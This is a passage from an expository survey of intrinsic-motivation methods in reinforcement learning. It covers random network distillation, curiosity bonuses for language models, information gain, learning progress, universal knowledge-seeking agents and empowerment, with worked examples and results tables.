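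The method failed in other games, and in some of them the agent scored worse than random play. Burda and colleagues cite *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey* as failures and suggest that the score may have little to do with what the agent finds by exploring, or that the agent may explore poorly. They attribute the successes partly to game design. Good designers lead players from one new thing to the next, so an agent that seeks the unpredictable tends to make progress. This may not be true of environments that weren't designed for curious players.

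The agents also avoided dying, even without the end-of-episode signal, when death only sent them back to the start of the game. Burda and colleagues' explanation is that the agent has seen the start many times and can predict it well, so returning there earns little reward. On this account, survival is a means to reward, and the agent avoids death only if the start is more predictable than what it would see by staying alive. If each death led to a new random maze, the same reward could favour dying.

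### Random network distillation

The noisy TV problem arises because the next observation can be random. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by having the agent predict a deterministic target instead.

1. Before training, the designer creates a *target* network $f$ with random weights and freezes it. It turns any observation $x$ into a vector $f(x)$.
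2. A second network, the *predictor* $\hat f$, learns to reproduce $f(x)$ on the observations that the agent collects.
3. The agent's bonus for observing $x$ is $\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\|^2$.

The target's output has no useful meaning, but it is always the same for a given image. The predictor is accurate on images similar to those it has trained on and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. The bonus depends on the current image and on what the predictor has learned from earlier ones, but not directly on the previous image or the action.

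Burda and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained predictors mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The more examples of that digit a predictor had trained on, the lower its error on new images of it. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target on every image, which would make the bonus zero everywhere. The experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalise that far.

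Random network distillation works as intended on the ten-channel television, because the predictor learns all ten images and the bonus fades. OpenAI called the method "immune" to the noisy TV problem, which seems too strong. A screen of pure static never shows the same image twice, so the bonus fades only if the predictor generalises from old static to new static. Bhaskara and Wang call the method a soft count-based bonus, and Pathak and colleagues had already pointed out that count-based methods can also get stuck on noise.

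Burda and colleagues compared the two kinds of curiosity by changing only what the predictor had to predict. In the "next observation" version, it predicted random features of the next image from the current image and the action. The table gives average scores at the end of training.

| Game | No bonus | Next observation | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 |
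| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 |
| *Pitfall!* | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| *Private Eye* | 105 | 33 | 8,666 |
| *Solaris* | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 |
| *Venture* | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation worked worse than no bonus. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't predict whether its next step would take it through the door, so the doorway kept earning it a bonus, as a noisy TV would.

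The agents' score stopped counting at "game over", but the novelty bonus carried over into the next game. Otherwise, an agent might avoid a dangerous jump towards a secret room, since dying would end all its future novelty bonuses. With the score removed, agents found more rooms when the bonus carried over, and one run found 21 of the first level's 24 rooms.

Researchers have since returned to predicting the future. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) trained a single network to encode observations and predict their encodings several steps ahead, and used its errors as the reward. A larger version beat the human benchmark on all ten Atari games the team had selected as the hardest to explore, and the method outperformed both the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation. But the Atari tests used reliable controls, so they didn't include the kind of noise that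 had trapped the earlier agent in the doorway.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues found that the agents they had trained with random network distillation often kept interacting with dangerous objects after collecting all the game rewards they could reliably get. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!* and called it "dancing with skulls".

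They suggest this may happen because such situations are hard to get into, so the agent has experienced fewer of them than safer ones. In a record of one game, the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, which fits this explanation. But the evidence for the dancing comes from watching the agents play, and it doesn't settle whether the trained policies pursue novelty as such.

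Curiosity rewards an agent for moving towards whatever its predictor gets wrong, and gives no weight to safety itself. This makes some agents avoid death and others play with skulls. An agent that dies goes back to the start of the game, which is familiar, so it loses reward. A safe ledge is familiar too, so an agent gains nothing by standing on it.

The same game also contains a test of keeping options open. The first level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the agent has to open two doors at the end, so it must save two keys and walk past easier doors that would give an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that their agent did this only rarely and by accident, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward. A perfect maximiser that planned far enough ahead might save the keys to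 reach the new rooms behind the last doors. The trained agents handled only short-term decisions well, such as whether to touch an object.

### Rewarding a language model for unlikely answers

In *CDE* (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models learning to solve mathematics problems. They first tried counting answers by hashing, but most of the model's solutions ended up in the same or neighbouring cells. They turned instead to the probabilities the model gives to its own answers.

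A language model writes an answer $o$ one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives each token a probability. For a question $q$ and an answer of $T$ tokens, the first bonus is

$$B(q,o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q),$$

the average surprise per token. This is the logarithm of the answer's *perplexity*. The total reward is

$$\tilde r = r + \omega \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B\right),$$

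where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Dai and colleagues set $\kappa = 3$ and $\alpha = 1$, and reduce the weight $\omega$ during training. The table shows the rewards for $\omega = 1$.

| Answer | Probability of each token | $B$ | Bonus after clipping | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct, unlikely | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
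| Wrong, confident | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, unlikely | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The bonus favours unusual correct answers and leaves confident mistakes with the largest penalty. Clipping the bonus is essential because the model itself is now the source of randomness. A model that picked every token at random from ten equally likely ones would produce 3.3 bits of surprise per token, the same as the ten-channel television, and without a limit on the bonus it could increase its reward by writing nonsense. With the limit, a wrong answer always has a negative reward.

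However, one of the two training methods, GRPO, weakens this limit. It samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, and half get −0.89 and half get −0.67, the rewards become −1 and +1, the same as if half the answers had been correct. The bonus can therefore supply the whole training signal on questions that the model cannot yet solve.

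The second bonus works with PPO, a method that also learns to estimate the final reward from a partly written answer. Dai and colleagues train several such estimators, each on a different random part of the data, and use the standard deviation of their estimates as the bonus, again up to a limit. The estimators should disagree most about the kinds of answers they rarely saw. Under simplifying assumptions, Dai and colleagues prove that this disagreement converges to a multiple of the elliptical count bonus. In training, the disagreement fell steadily, as a count bonus would.

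The tests of both bonuses used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and four sets of competition problems. With GRPO, the perplexity bonus raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. With PPO, the other bonus raised the average from 46.5% to 48.6% with sixteen estimators, but only to 46.6% with two. The perplexity bonus helped only when its weight fell during training; at a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2%. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early on and then switched it off abruptly.

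Some of the larger gains on individual tests should be treated with caution. With four estimators, the model solved 45.5% of the 2025 AIME problems at least once in 16 tries, up from 33.7%. But when Dai and colleagues varied the fraction of data that each estimator trained on, this figure dropped to 39.1%, while the average over all the tests barely changed.

They also found that ordinary GRPO training made the model's confidence less informative. Early on, correct answers had lower perplexity than wrong ones, but the gap gradually disappeared. With the perplexity bonus, the gap remained throughout training.

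A later paper, *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, questions whether CDE counts as curiosity. It classifies CDE among methods with the wrong prediction target, because the perplexity bonus is computed from the model's own output rather than from how an environment responds to its actions. For example, a model may fully understand a proof but be unsure how to word it. The objection is weaker against the second bonus, because its estimators predict whether a checker will accept the answer.

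*Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites CDE but uses curiosity to trigger information lookups instead of as a training reward. Its smartphone agent predicts the next screen and compares the prediction with what appears. When the mismatches in an app total more than a threshold, the agent looks up the app's documentation. This raised success rates by six percentage points on average.

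Other work applies the older methods more directly. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses as a baseline a version of random network distillation whose predictor and target both take the language model's internal activations as input. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* mentions a method, similar to the perplexity bonus, that gives extra weight to correct answers to which the model assigned low probability.

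Language models may not always need such a bonus. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions by searching for text and receives a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. The range of questions the agent could solve grew more when it was rewarded only for correct answers. The comparison is imperfect, because a hardware conflict stopped the run with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps. But the original model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per question, so a novelty bonus had little to add.

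## Rewards for information and learning progress

An agent rewarded for surprise stays at the television because it keeps being surprised there. A reward for *information gain* avoids this because a surprise counts only if it changes what the agent believes about how its world works.

### Eight boxes and three bits

Suppose a key lies in one of eight boxes, and the agent considers all eight equally likely. Each possible location is a "world" $w$, and the agent gives it a probability $p(w)$, here 1/8. After an observation $o$, the agent updates this to $p(w \mid o)$. Its information gain is the divergence between its new and old beliefs:

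$$G(o) = \sum_w p(w \mid o)\,\log_2 \frac{p(w \mid o)}{p(w)}.$$

The agent has a scale that shows whether the key is among the boxes on it. If the agent weighs four boxes, then whatever the result, four worlds remain and the probability of each doubles from 1/8 to 1/4. The gain is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. If the agent opens a single box instead, it has a 1/8 chance of finding the key, which yields 3 bits, and a 7/8 chance of finding the box empty, which yields $\log_2(8/7)$, or about 0.19 bits. The average is 0.54 bits, so weighing four boxes is the better first step.

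Both methods yield 3 bits in total. Three weighings find the key and yield 1 bit each. If the agent instead opens boxes one by one and finds the key in the fifth, the four empty boxes yield 0.19, 0.22, 0.26 and 0.32 bits, and the fifth yields 2 bits.

To see why the total can't be higher on average, write $H$ for the *entropy* of the agent's beliefs, a measure of its uncertainty. For eight equally likely worlds, $H = \log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The expected gain from an observation is

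$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_o p(o) \sum_w p(w \mid o) \log_2 \frac{p(w \mid o)}{p(w)} = H_{\text{before}} - \mathbb{E}[H_{\text{after}}].$$

The second equality holds because the agent's possible new beliefs, weighted by how likely it thinks each of them is, average out to its old beliefs. The expected reward at each step is therefore the expected fall in a score of the agent's beliefs. When we add up the steps, the entropy after one observation cancels with the entropy before the next, leaving

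$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total gain}] = H_{\text{start}} - \mathbb{E}[H_{\text{end}}] \le 3 \text{ bits},$$

since entropy is never negative.

This limit applies to the average, and a single run can exceed it if observations are unreliable. Suppose the scale is wrong one time in ten. The agent weighs the left four boxes, and the scale indicates that the key is among them. The agent's confidence in the left half rises from 50% to 90%, which yields 0.53 bits. A second weighing indicates the opposite, and the agent's confidence falls back to 50%, which yields another 0.74 bits. The agent has now collected 1.27 bits, although its beliefs are the same as at the start.

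If the agent already knows that the channels are random, watching the ten-channel television gives it no information about which of the eight worlds it is in, because each channel is equally likely in all of them. Each picture still gives it 3.32 bits of surprise.

If the agent doesn't know how often each channel appears, the television is worth watching for a while. Suppose the agent starts by considering every possible set of ten frequencies equally likely. The first picture yields an average of 0.54 bits of information about the frequencies. After 100 pictures spread evenly over the channels, the next one yields about 0.06 bits, and after 1,000 it yields about 0.006. The total grows more and more slowly, but it has no upper limit in this case because specifying the frequencies exactly would take infinitely many bits.

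### VIME and vanishing bonuses

Unlike the agent with the boxes, a game-playing agent can't list its possible worlds. In 2016, Houthooft and colleagues introduced an approximation called VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), which uses a *Bayesian neural network* to predict the next state. Each connection's weight in this network has a probability distribution instead of the single number used in an ordinary network. The distribution is wide when the agent has seen little evidence about the weight. After each step, the agent adjusts these distributions to fit what it has just observed, and its bonus is the divergence between the new distributions and the old ones. "Variational" means that the method uses simple distributions in place of the exact answer from Bayes' rule, which would take too much computation.

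In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) point out that VIME came without a proof that its bonus would fade. They give a proof for information gain in general, assuming that the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action, plus random noise. If the agent's beliefs converge on the true function as it collects data, the information gain from a further observation converges to zero, however large the noise. In the limit, an agent that maximises task reward plus this bonus therefore values states exactly as an agent without the bonus would.

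The proof assumes that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. It also says nothing about speed, so Caron and colleagues derive a rate for one common type of model. After $n$ observations the bonus shrinks in proportion to

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the unknown function is. With $d = 2$ and $\alpha = 2$, halving the bonus takes 8 times as much data. With $d = 6$, it takes 32 times as much. A count bonus halves after 4 times as many visits, but each visit tells the agent about only one state-action pair, whereas the smooth model also learns about neighbouring ones.

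There is also a practical problem. The agent knows its information gain only after it has acted and updated its beliefs, which is too late for planning. Caron and colleagues use the *expected* information gain instead, and estimate it with a group of networks trained to predict the same thing:

$$\text{expected gain} = H[\text{average prediction}] - \text{average of } H[\text{each prediction}].$$

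For example, an agent might use four networks to predict where each of two doors leads. Two networks give a probability of 1 that the first door leads to the kitchen, and the other two give a probability of 1 that it leads to the cellar. The average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each network's own prediction has an entropy of zero, so the expected gain is 1 bit. The second door leads to one of the two rooms at random each time, and all four networks have learned this. The average prediction is again 50–50, but each network's own prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, so the expected gain is zero. The reward therefore measures disagreement between the networks. Dai and colleagues' bonus for language models, which rewards answers that several estimators score differently, is based on a similar idea.

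In a small demonstration by Caron and colleagues, some regions of the data were much noisier than others. The entropy of the average prediction was highest where the data were noisiest, even though the networks had plenty of data there, but the expected gain stayed low. The expected gain is only an estimate, though. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the agent has no reason to look further.

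### Learning progress

A *learning progress* objective rewards the agent for improving its model. The designer can measure this improvement by comparing the model's performance at two times, which doesn't require a probability for every possible world.

Schmidhuber's version is based on data compression. Let $C(p, h)$ be the number of bits that a compression program $p$ needs to store the agent's history $h$. When learning turns the program $p_{\text{old}}$ into $p_{\text{new}}$, the reward is

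$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h),$$

the number of bits saved on the same history.

Suppose the television shows its ten channels in a fixed order, but the agent's program treats them as random. The program needs 332 bits to store 100 pictures. If it learns the order, it only has to store the starting channel and the rule, which might take 30 bits, so the reward is the roughly 300 bits saved. After that the agent earns no more reward from the television, because the program can already predict every picture. If the channels really are random, no program can store them in fewer than 3.32 bits per picture on average, so the agent earns no reward, except once for correcting any wrong initial estimates of how often each channel appears.

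Oudeyer and Kaplan's version compares prediction errors. The agent groups similar situations into regions and, for each region, keeps a record of its errors. The reward for acting in a region is

$$r = \bar e_{\text{earlier}} - \bar e_{\text{recent}},$$

where $\bar e_{\text{earlier}}$ and $\bar e_{\text{recent}}$ are the average errors over an earlier and a more recent set of predictions. Once the agent has learned the television's frequencies, its squared error is 0.9 for every picture. The difference is 0.9 − 0.9, and watching earns nothing. A corridor that the agent already knows also earns nothing, because the error there was zero before and is zero now. The reward is highest where the agent is currently getting better.

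Without the regions, an agent could appear to make progress without learning anything. If it watched television for ten steps and then walked along the familiar corridor for ten, its average error would fall from 0.9 to zero. Dividing the world into regions prevents this only if each region contains situations of similar difficulty.

Random fluctuations cause a different problem. Suppose the agent guesses which channel comes next and records each guess as right or wrong. It's wrong 90% of the time, but in any 20 guesses the error rate may easily be 85% or 95%. The difference in error rate between two such sets averages zero. But if the designer rewards improvements and ignores declines, the average reward is about 0.04 per comparison, and it never fades. Rewarding changes in both directions, perhaps so that the agent returns to skills it is forgetting, doubles this to about 0.08. Either way,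 the noisy television again gives a small permanent reward. Averaging over more guesses shrinks this reward but also makes the agent slower to notice real progress.

Learning progress can also be too low a reward for tasks the agent could eventually learn. An agent that has to complete fifty steps correctly before anything changes sees no improvement during its early attempts, so the task looks the same as one it can never learn. Likewise, a television controlled by a pseudo-random number generator follows an exact rule, but a learner that can't find the rule will make no progress in predicting it. Learning progress depends on the learner as well as the environment, so a region that gives no reward now might give a large one to an agent with a better model.

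### Universal knowledge-seeking agents

Studies of what an agent would do with unlimited computing power and knowledge as its only goal usually start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more initial weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau replaced the reward with the goal of exploring the world completely, so that the agent would not need a teacher to give it rewards.

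Two versions of this agent exist, and Leike and Hutter (2015) set out both in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Let $h$ be a history of actions and observations up to some final step $m$, and let $\xi(h)$ be the probability that the agent's weighted mixture of environments gave to those observations in response to those actions. Let $w(\nu)$ be the agent's initial weight on environment $\nu$ and $w(\nu \mid h)$ its weight after seeing $h$. From the start of the agent's life, the two versions maximise the expected values of these utilities:

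$$U_{\text{entropy}}(h) = -\log_2 \xi(h), \qquad U_{\text{information}}(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\log_2 \frac{w(\nu \mid h)}{w(\nu)}.$$

The *entropy-seeking* and *information-seeking* agents each have a utility function over action-observation histories. The entropy-seeking agent scores a history by its total surprise. The information-seeking agent scores it by how much it has changed the agent's beliefs, which is the information gain from the eight-box example applied to a whole lifetime. On average, the two scores differ by the randomness that would remain if the agent already knew which environment it was in. A deterministic environment has no such randomness, so there the two agents have the same goal.

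The two agents behave differently when a television is available. Suppose each has ten steps, the eight boxes, a reliable scale and the ten-channel television. The entropy-seeking agent can collect 33.2 bits by watching television for all ten steps, but only 26.3 bits if it spends three of them finding the key, so it never looks for the key. The information-seeking agent collects 3 bits from finding the key and nothing from the television. It will use the scale three times, and it gets the same reward whether it does so at the start or the end of the ten steps.

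Aslanides (2016) tested working approximations of these agents in *AIXIJS*, a set of programs that run in a web browser. On a grid with a source of noise, two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and stayed with the noise, while the information-seeking agent explored normally. In another run, on a 10 × 10 maze with one tile that dispensed rewards at random, the information-seeking agent had visited every reachable tile well before step 200, but was still uncertain which tiles dispensed rewards. With one type of model, the entropy-seeking agents collected more task reward than an agent designed to maximise it, and Aslanides had no good hypothesis for why.

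Besides noise, the possibility that the environment will end can mislead an entropy-seeking agent. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely worlds. Action $\alpha$ would reveal which one is real, but the environment continues after it with a probability of only 0.1. After action $\beta$, the environment continues with a probability of 0.5, and the agent always sees the same thing. A naive entropy calculation gives 0.43 bits for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, so the agent chooses $\beta$, which teaches it nothing. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible observations to add up to 1 before calculating the entropy corrects the error, making $\alpha$ worth 1 bit and $\beta$ worth zero.

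The theorems about what these agents learn differ in the same way:

| | Deterministic computable environments | Random computable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy-seeking | The value of its policy converges to the optimal value | Noise can distract it from learning |
| Information-seeking | The value of its policy converges to the optimal value | It learns to predict the results of all actions, including those it doesn't take |

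As Leike and Hutter explain, a Bayesian agent with the same initial beliefs eventually learns how well its own policy does, but it may never learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent that always goes right in the corridor can predict its own future perfectly and still be wrong about the rooms to its left. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) prove in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that the information-seeking agent does learn what other actions would have led to. They also show that it doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since a trap with nothing left to observe would cut off all further learning.

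No computer could run these agents exactly. Leike and Hutter show that nearly optimal versions are *limit computable*, which means a program could keep improving its answer and eventually settle on a correct one, but could never tell that it had finished. They also discuss BayesExp, an agent by Lattimore that seeks knowledge only part of the time. When the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp explores for a fixed period, and otherwise it pursues the task reward. The threshold falls over time, but the share of steps spent exploring still shrinks toward zero. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible task performance also goes to zero, provided it discounts the future suitably.

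*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories, including the entropy-seeking agent's, and proves that each has an optimal policy.

### How people and language models choose what to learn

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares what language models and people choose to practise in a game with no assigned goal. The models were not trained to seek learning progress.

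The game has six magic potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some of the longer recipes build on shorter ones. On each trial, the player picks a potion, tries a recipe and finds out whether it worked. After a short practice phase, players had 144 trials in which they could choose any potion. They then took a surprise test on all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. The 175 human players received no extra payment or credit for learning recipes. Five language models played a text version 50 times each, with their earlier choices and results included in the prompt.

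The table gives averages. *Variety* is the entropy of a player's choices, measured with natural logarithms, and would be 1.79 for a player who chose all six potions equally often.

| Player | Correct in free trials | Correct in test on the six potions | Chose the same potion again | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
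| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

GPT-5 and Qwen3 typically found one easy recipe and brewed that potion over and over. They succeeded far more often than people during the free trials, but in the test they did little better than a player who knew one recipe out of six. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also kept choosing one potion, usually the first on the list, but mostly failed to make it. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, switched potions more often than people and learned few recipes. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro learned nearly all the recipes. People differed widely, whereas runs of the same model tended to be alike.

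*Latent learning progress drives autonomous goal selection in human reinforcement learning* (2024), an earlier paper on the same human players, attributes their choices to learning progress. Molinaro and colleagues did not measure learning progress in the models, so their comparison doesn't directly test whether the models follow it. But the results make it unlikely that GPT-5 and Qwen3 do. The recipes never change, so a player who has found one learns nothing by using it again. People might repeat a recipe to remember it, but the models had their past results in the prompt. A player that maximised learning progress would have moved on to another potion. Claude's repeated failures also brought little progress, although a two-ingredient potion has only 12 possible recipes and trying each in turn would have solved it. Gemini's choices are compatible with learning progress, but a count bonus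 for rarely chosen potions could produce similar ones.

Asking the models to reason step by step changed some of these results. Qwen3's rate of choosing the same potion again fell from 94% to 69%, and its test score doubled to 38%. Gemini got every test question on the six potions right. GPT-5's repetition rate rose to 98%, and its test score rose only to 32%. Telling models to act like the human participants had little effect. Claude did better when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, getting 45% of its free trials right, so part of its poor result with the potions came from the story around the task.

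The main runs used GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and newer models have since replaced most of those in the study. Molinaro and colleagues also connected a later model, GPT-5.4, to the online game that the people had played, and their conclusions stayed the same.

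## Empowerment, a reward for control over the future

Bonuses for novelty or learning fade as an agent gets to know its world, and eventually give it little reason to prefer one room to another. Empowerment still differs between rooms, because it measures how much the agent could do from each one, whether or not it has done those things before.

### From actions to outcomes

The definition uses two ideas from the theory of communication. *Mutual information* is the amount that one thing reveals about another, on average. If $A$ is an action and $S'$ is the state that follows it, their mutual information is

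$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A),$$

where $H(S')$ is an observer's uncertainty about the next state before learning the action, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on or off. If the lamp works, the choice carries 1 bit into its state. If the bulb is dead, the choice carries nothing. It also carries nothing if the person always chooses "on", because then nobody was uncertain about the outcome.

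*Channel capacity* is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce. A working lamp has a capacity of 1 bit even if its owner never turns it off. The $n$-step empowerment of a state $s$ is the capacity from the agent's next $n$ actions to the state that follows them:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s).$$

The maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of $n$ actions. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) stress that the maximizing distribution is not the agent's policy. An agent that seeks empowerment works out how much it could do from each state and heads for the state where it could do the most, but it doesn't have to use those options once it gets there.

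Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, measure the information that reaches the agent's sensors, so an effect counts only if the agent can perceive it. Suppose a robot's only sensor detects whether it is touching a wall. In the middle of a large room, its one-step empowerment is zero because every move gives the same reading. It is 1 bit when the robot is one step from a wall. If the agent can see the full state, as in the examples below, the two definitions agree.

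### Five moves on a grid

An agent on a large grid can stay where it is or move north, south, east or west. A move into a wall leaves it in place. Each sequence of moves has only one result, so $H(S' \mid A)$ is zero and the mutual information is $H(S')$. That entropy is highest when the reachable cells are equally likely, which makes empowerment the base-2 logarithm of their number.

| Starting point | Cells within one step | One-step empowerment | Cells within two steps | Two-step empowerment |
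|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| At a wall, away from corners | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Where actions do nothing | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

In the corner, an agent that picked all five moves equally often would stay in place three times out of five, and its moves would carry only 1.37 bits. The agent can reach 1.58 bits by choosing the blocked moves less often, so that each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third.

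If part of the grid is icy, an agent there moves as intended half the time and otherwise lands on one of the five cells at random. The intended cell then has a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. Knowing the chosen move still leaves 1.77 bits of uncertainty about where the agent will end up, so one-step empowerment in the open is 2.32 − 1.77, or 0.55 bits. If the ice made every move completely random, each step would still bring 2.32 bits of surprise, but empowerment would be zero. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) uses noise of this kind to give agents a reason to avoid others whose behaviour they can't predict.

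For the same reason, a noisy television adds little empowerment. In room 3 of the corridor, the action "watch" gives the agent a fourth distinguishable outcome, which raises its one-step empowerment from 1.58 to 2 bits. The ten channels count as one outcome because the agent can't choose between them. If the agent could select the channel with a remote control, it would have 13 outcomes and 3.70 bits of empowerment.

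The choice of $n$ matters too. On a 10 × 10 grid, an agent with 18 or more steps can reach any cell from any other, so its empowerment is $\log_2 100$, or 6.64 bits, everywhere, and it has no reason to leave the corner. Klyubin and colleagues also point out that, in their formula, the agent chooses all $n$ actions in advance. On ice, an agent that could correct its slips as it moved might have more control than the formula gives it.

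### The aim of keeping options open

In *Empowerment* (2005), the same three researchers criticised the usual practice of designing and adjusting a utility function for each new case. They wanted a measure that would suit any body in any environment. They interpreted the pursuit of food, social status and money as a "drive towards states providing more options", and compared empowerment to mobility in the board game Othello, where more available moves are a useful sign of a strong position.

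Salge and colleagues suggest that empowerment could guide an organism towards survival where evolution has not yet produced a more specific drive. Evolution would favour keeping options open as a means to survival, but an agent built to maximise empowerment values options for their own sake. Salge and colleagues also note that a drive that usually helps survival can reliably cause harmful behaviour in some circumstances.

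Klyubin and colleagues tested the idea on a cart with a pole hinged to its top. At each step, the agent could push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and it could observe the pole's angle after ten pushes. They didn't tell it to balance the pole, but it kept the pole upright by choosing the push that led to the state with the highest ten-step empowerment. Once the pole leans too far, no sequence of ten pushes can affect where it ends up, so empowerment there is zero. Some states in which the pole leaned but was swinging back towards the vertical had about 0.07 bits more empowerment than the upright one, but the agent couldn't reach them by its own actions.

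Empowerment can also lead agents to change their surroundings. Salge and colleagues put agents with different bodies into a simple block world inspired by *Minecraft*. The agents rearranged the blocks in ways that suited their abilities, so agents with different bodies left visibly different landscapes. They also dealt with hazards and made the world easier for themselves to move through.

### A fixed quantity with a changing estimate

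True empowerment depends only on the current state and how the world works, so a reward equal to it is state-based. But an agent rarely knows its exact state and all the rules of its world.

Klyubin and colleagues distinguish "objective" empowerment, which uses the true state, from "subjective" empowerment, which uses only what the agent can infer from its actions and observations. Subjective empowerment can therefore differ between two occasions when the true state is the same. In one experiment, a robot dog tilted its head while a sensor measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. A book placed there changed the effect of each tilt, so knowing about the book increased the robot's empowerment. The researchers looked for a way the robot could infer the book's presence from its past actions and sensor readings.

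Learning how the world works has a similar effect. Suppose the wall north of the corner contains a hidden door. An agent that has never tried it estimates the corner's one-step empowerment at 1.58 bits. After walking through it once, the agent raises its estimate to 2 bits. The reward during training therefore depends on the agent's history, although the true empowerment does not. Unlike a count bonus, the estimate doesn't have to shrink towards zero, and it should stop changing once the agent's model is correct.

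### Guessing the action from its result

Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, describe the standard way to compute channel capacity, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It uses an inverse model $q(a \mid s, s')$, which guesses the action from the states before and after it. The algorithm maximises

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{q(a \mid s, s')}{p(a \mid s)}\right],$$

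which measures how much seeing the result helps the model to guess the action. $F$ is never higher than the mutual information, and equals it when the guesses follow Bayes' rule.

Take a corner with walls to the south and west, and suppose the agent starts by choosing all five moves equally often.

1. The algorithm finds the best guesses. If the agent moved north or east, the result reveals the action. If it is still in the corner, then "stay", "south" and "west" each have a probability of 1/3.
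2. It then gives more probability to the moves that are easier to identify. Each move gets a weight equal to the probability of guessing it correctly, which is 1 for north and east and 1/3 for each of the others. The weights add up to 3, so north and east get a probability of 1/3 each and the other three moves get 1/9 each.

All three outcomes now have a probability of 1/3, and $F$ has risen from 1.37 to 1.58 bits, which is the corner's empowerment. In noisy environments, the algorithm has to repeat the two steps many times.

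This becomes impractical when $n$ is large, since five moves over ten steps give 9,765,625 sequences. In 2015, Mohamed and Rezende proposed *variational* methods, which make the calculation feasible in environments with many dimensions. A neural network can learn the inverse model from experience, and $F$ is then a lower bound on the true value. The bound may be far too low early in training. For example, if the network gave all five moves the same probability whatever the result, the estimated empowerment of every cell would be zero.

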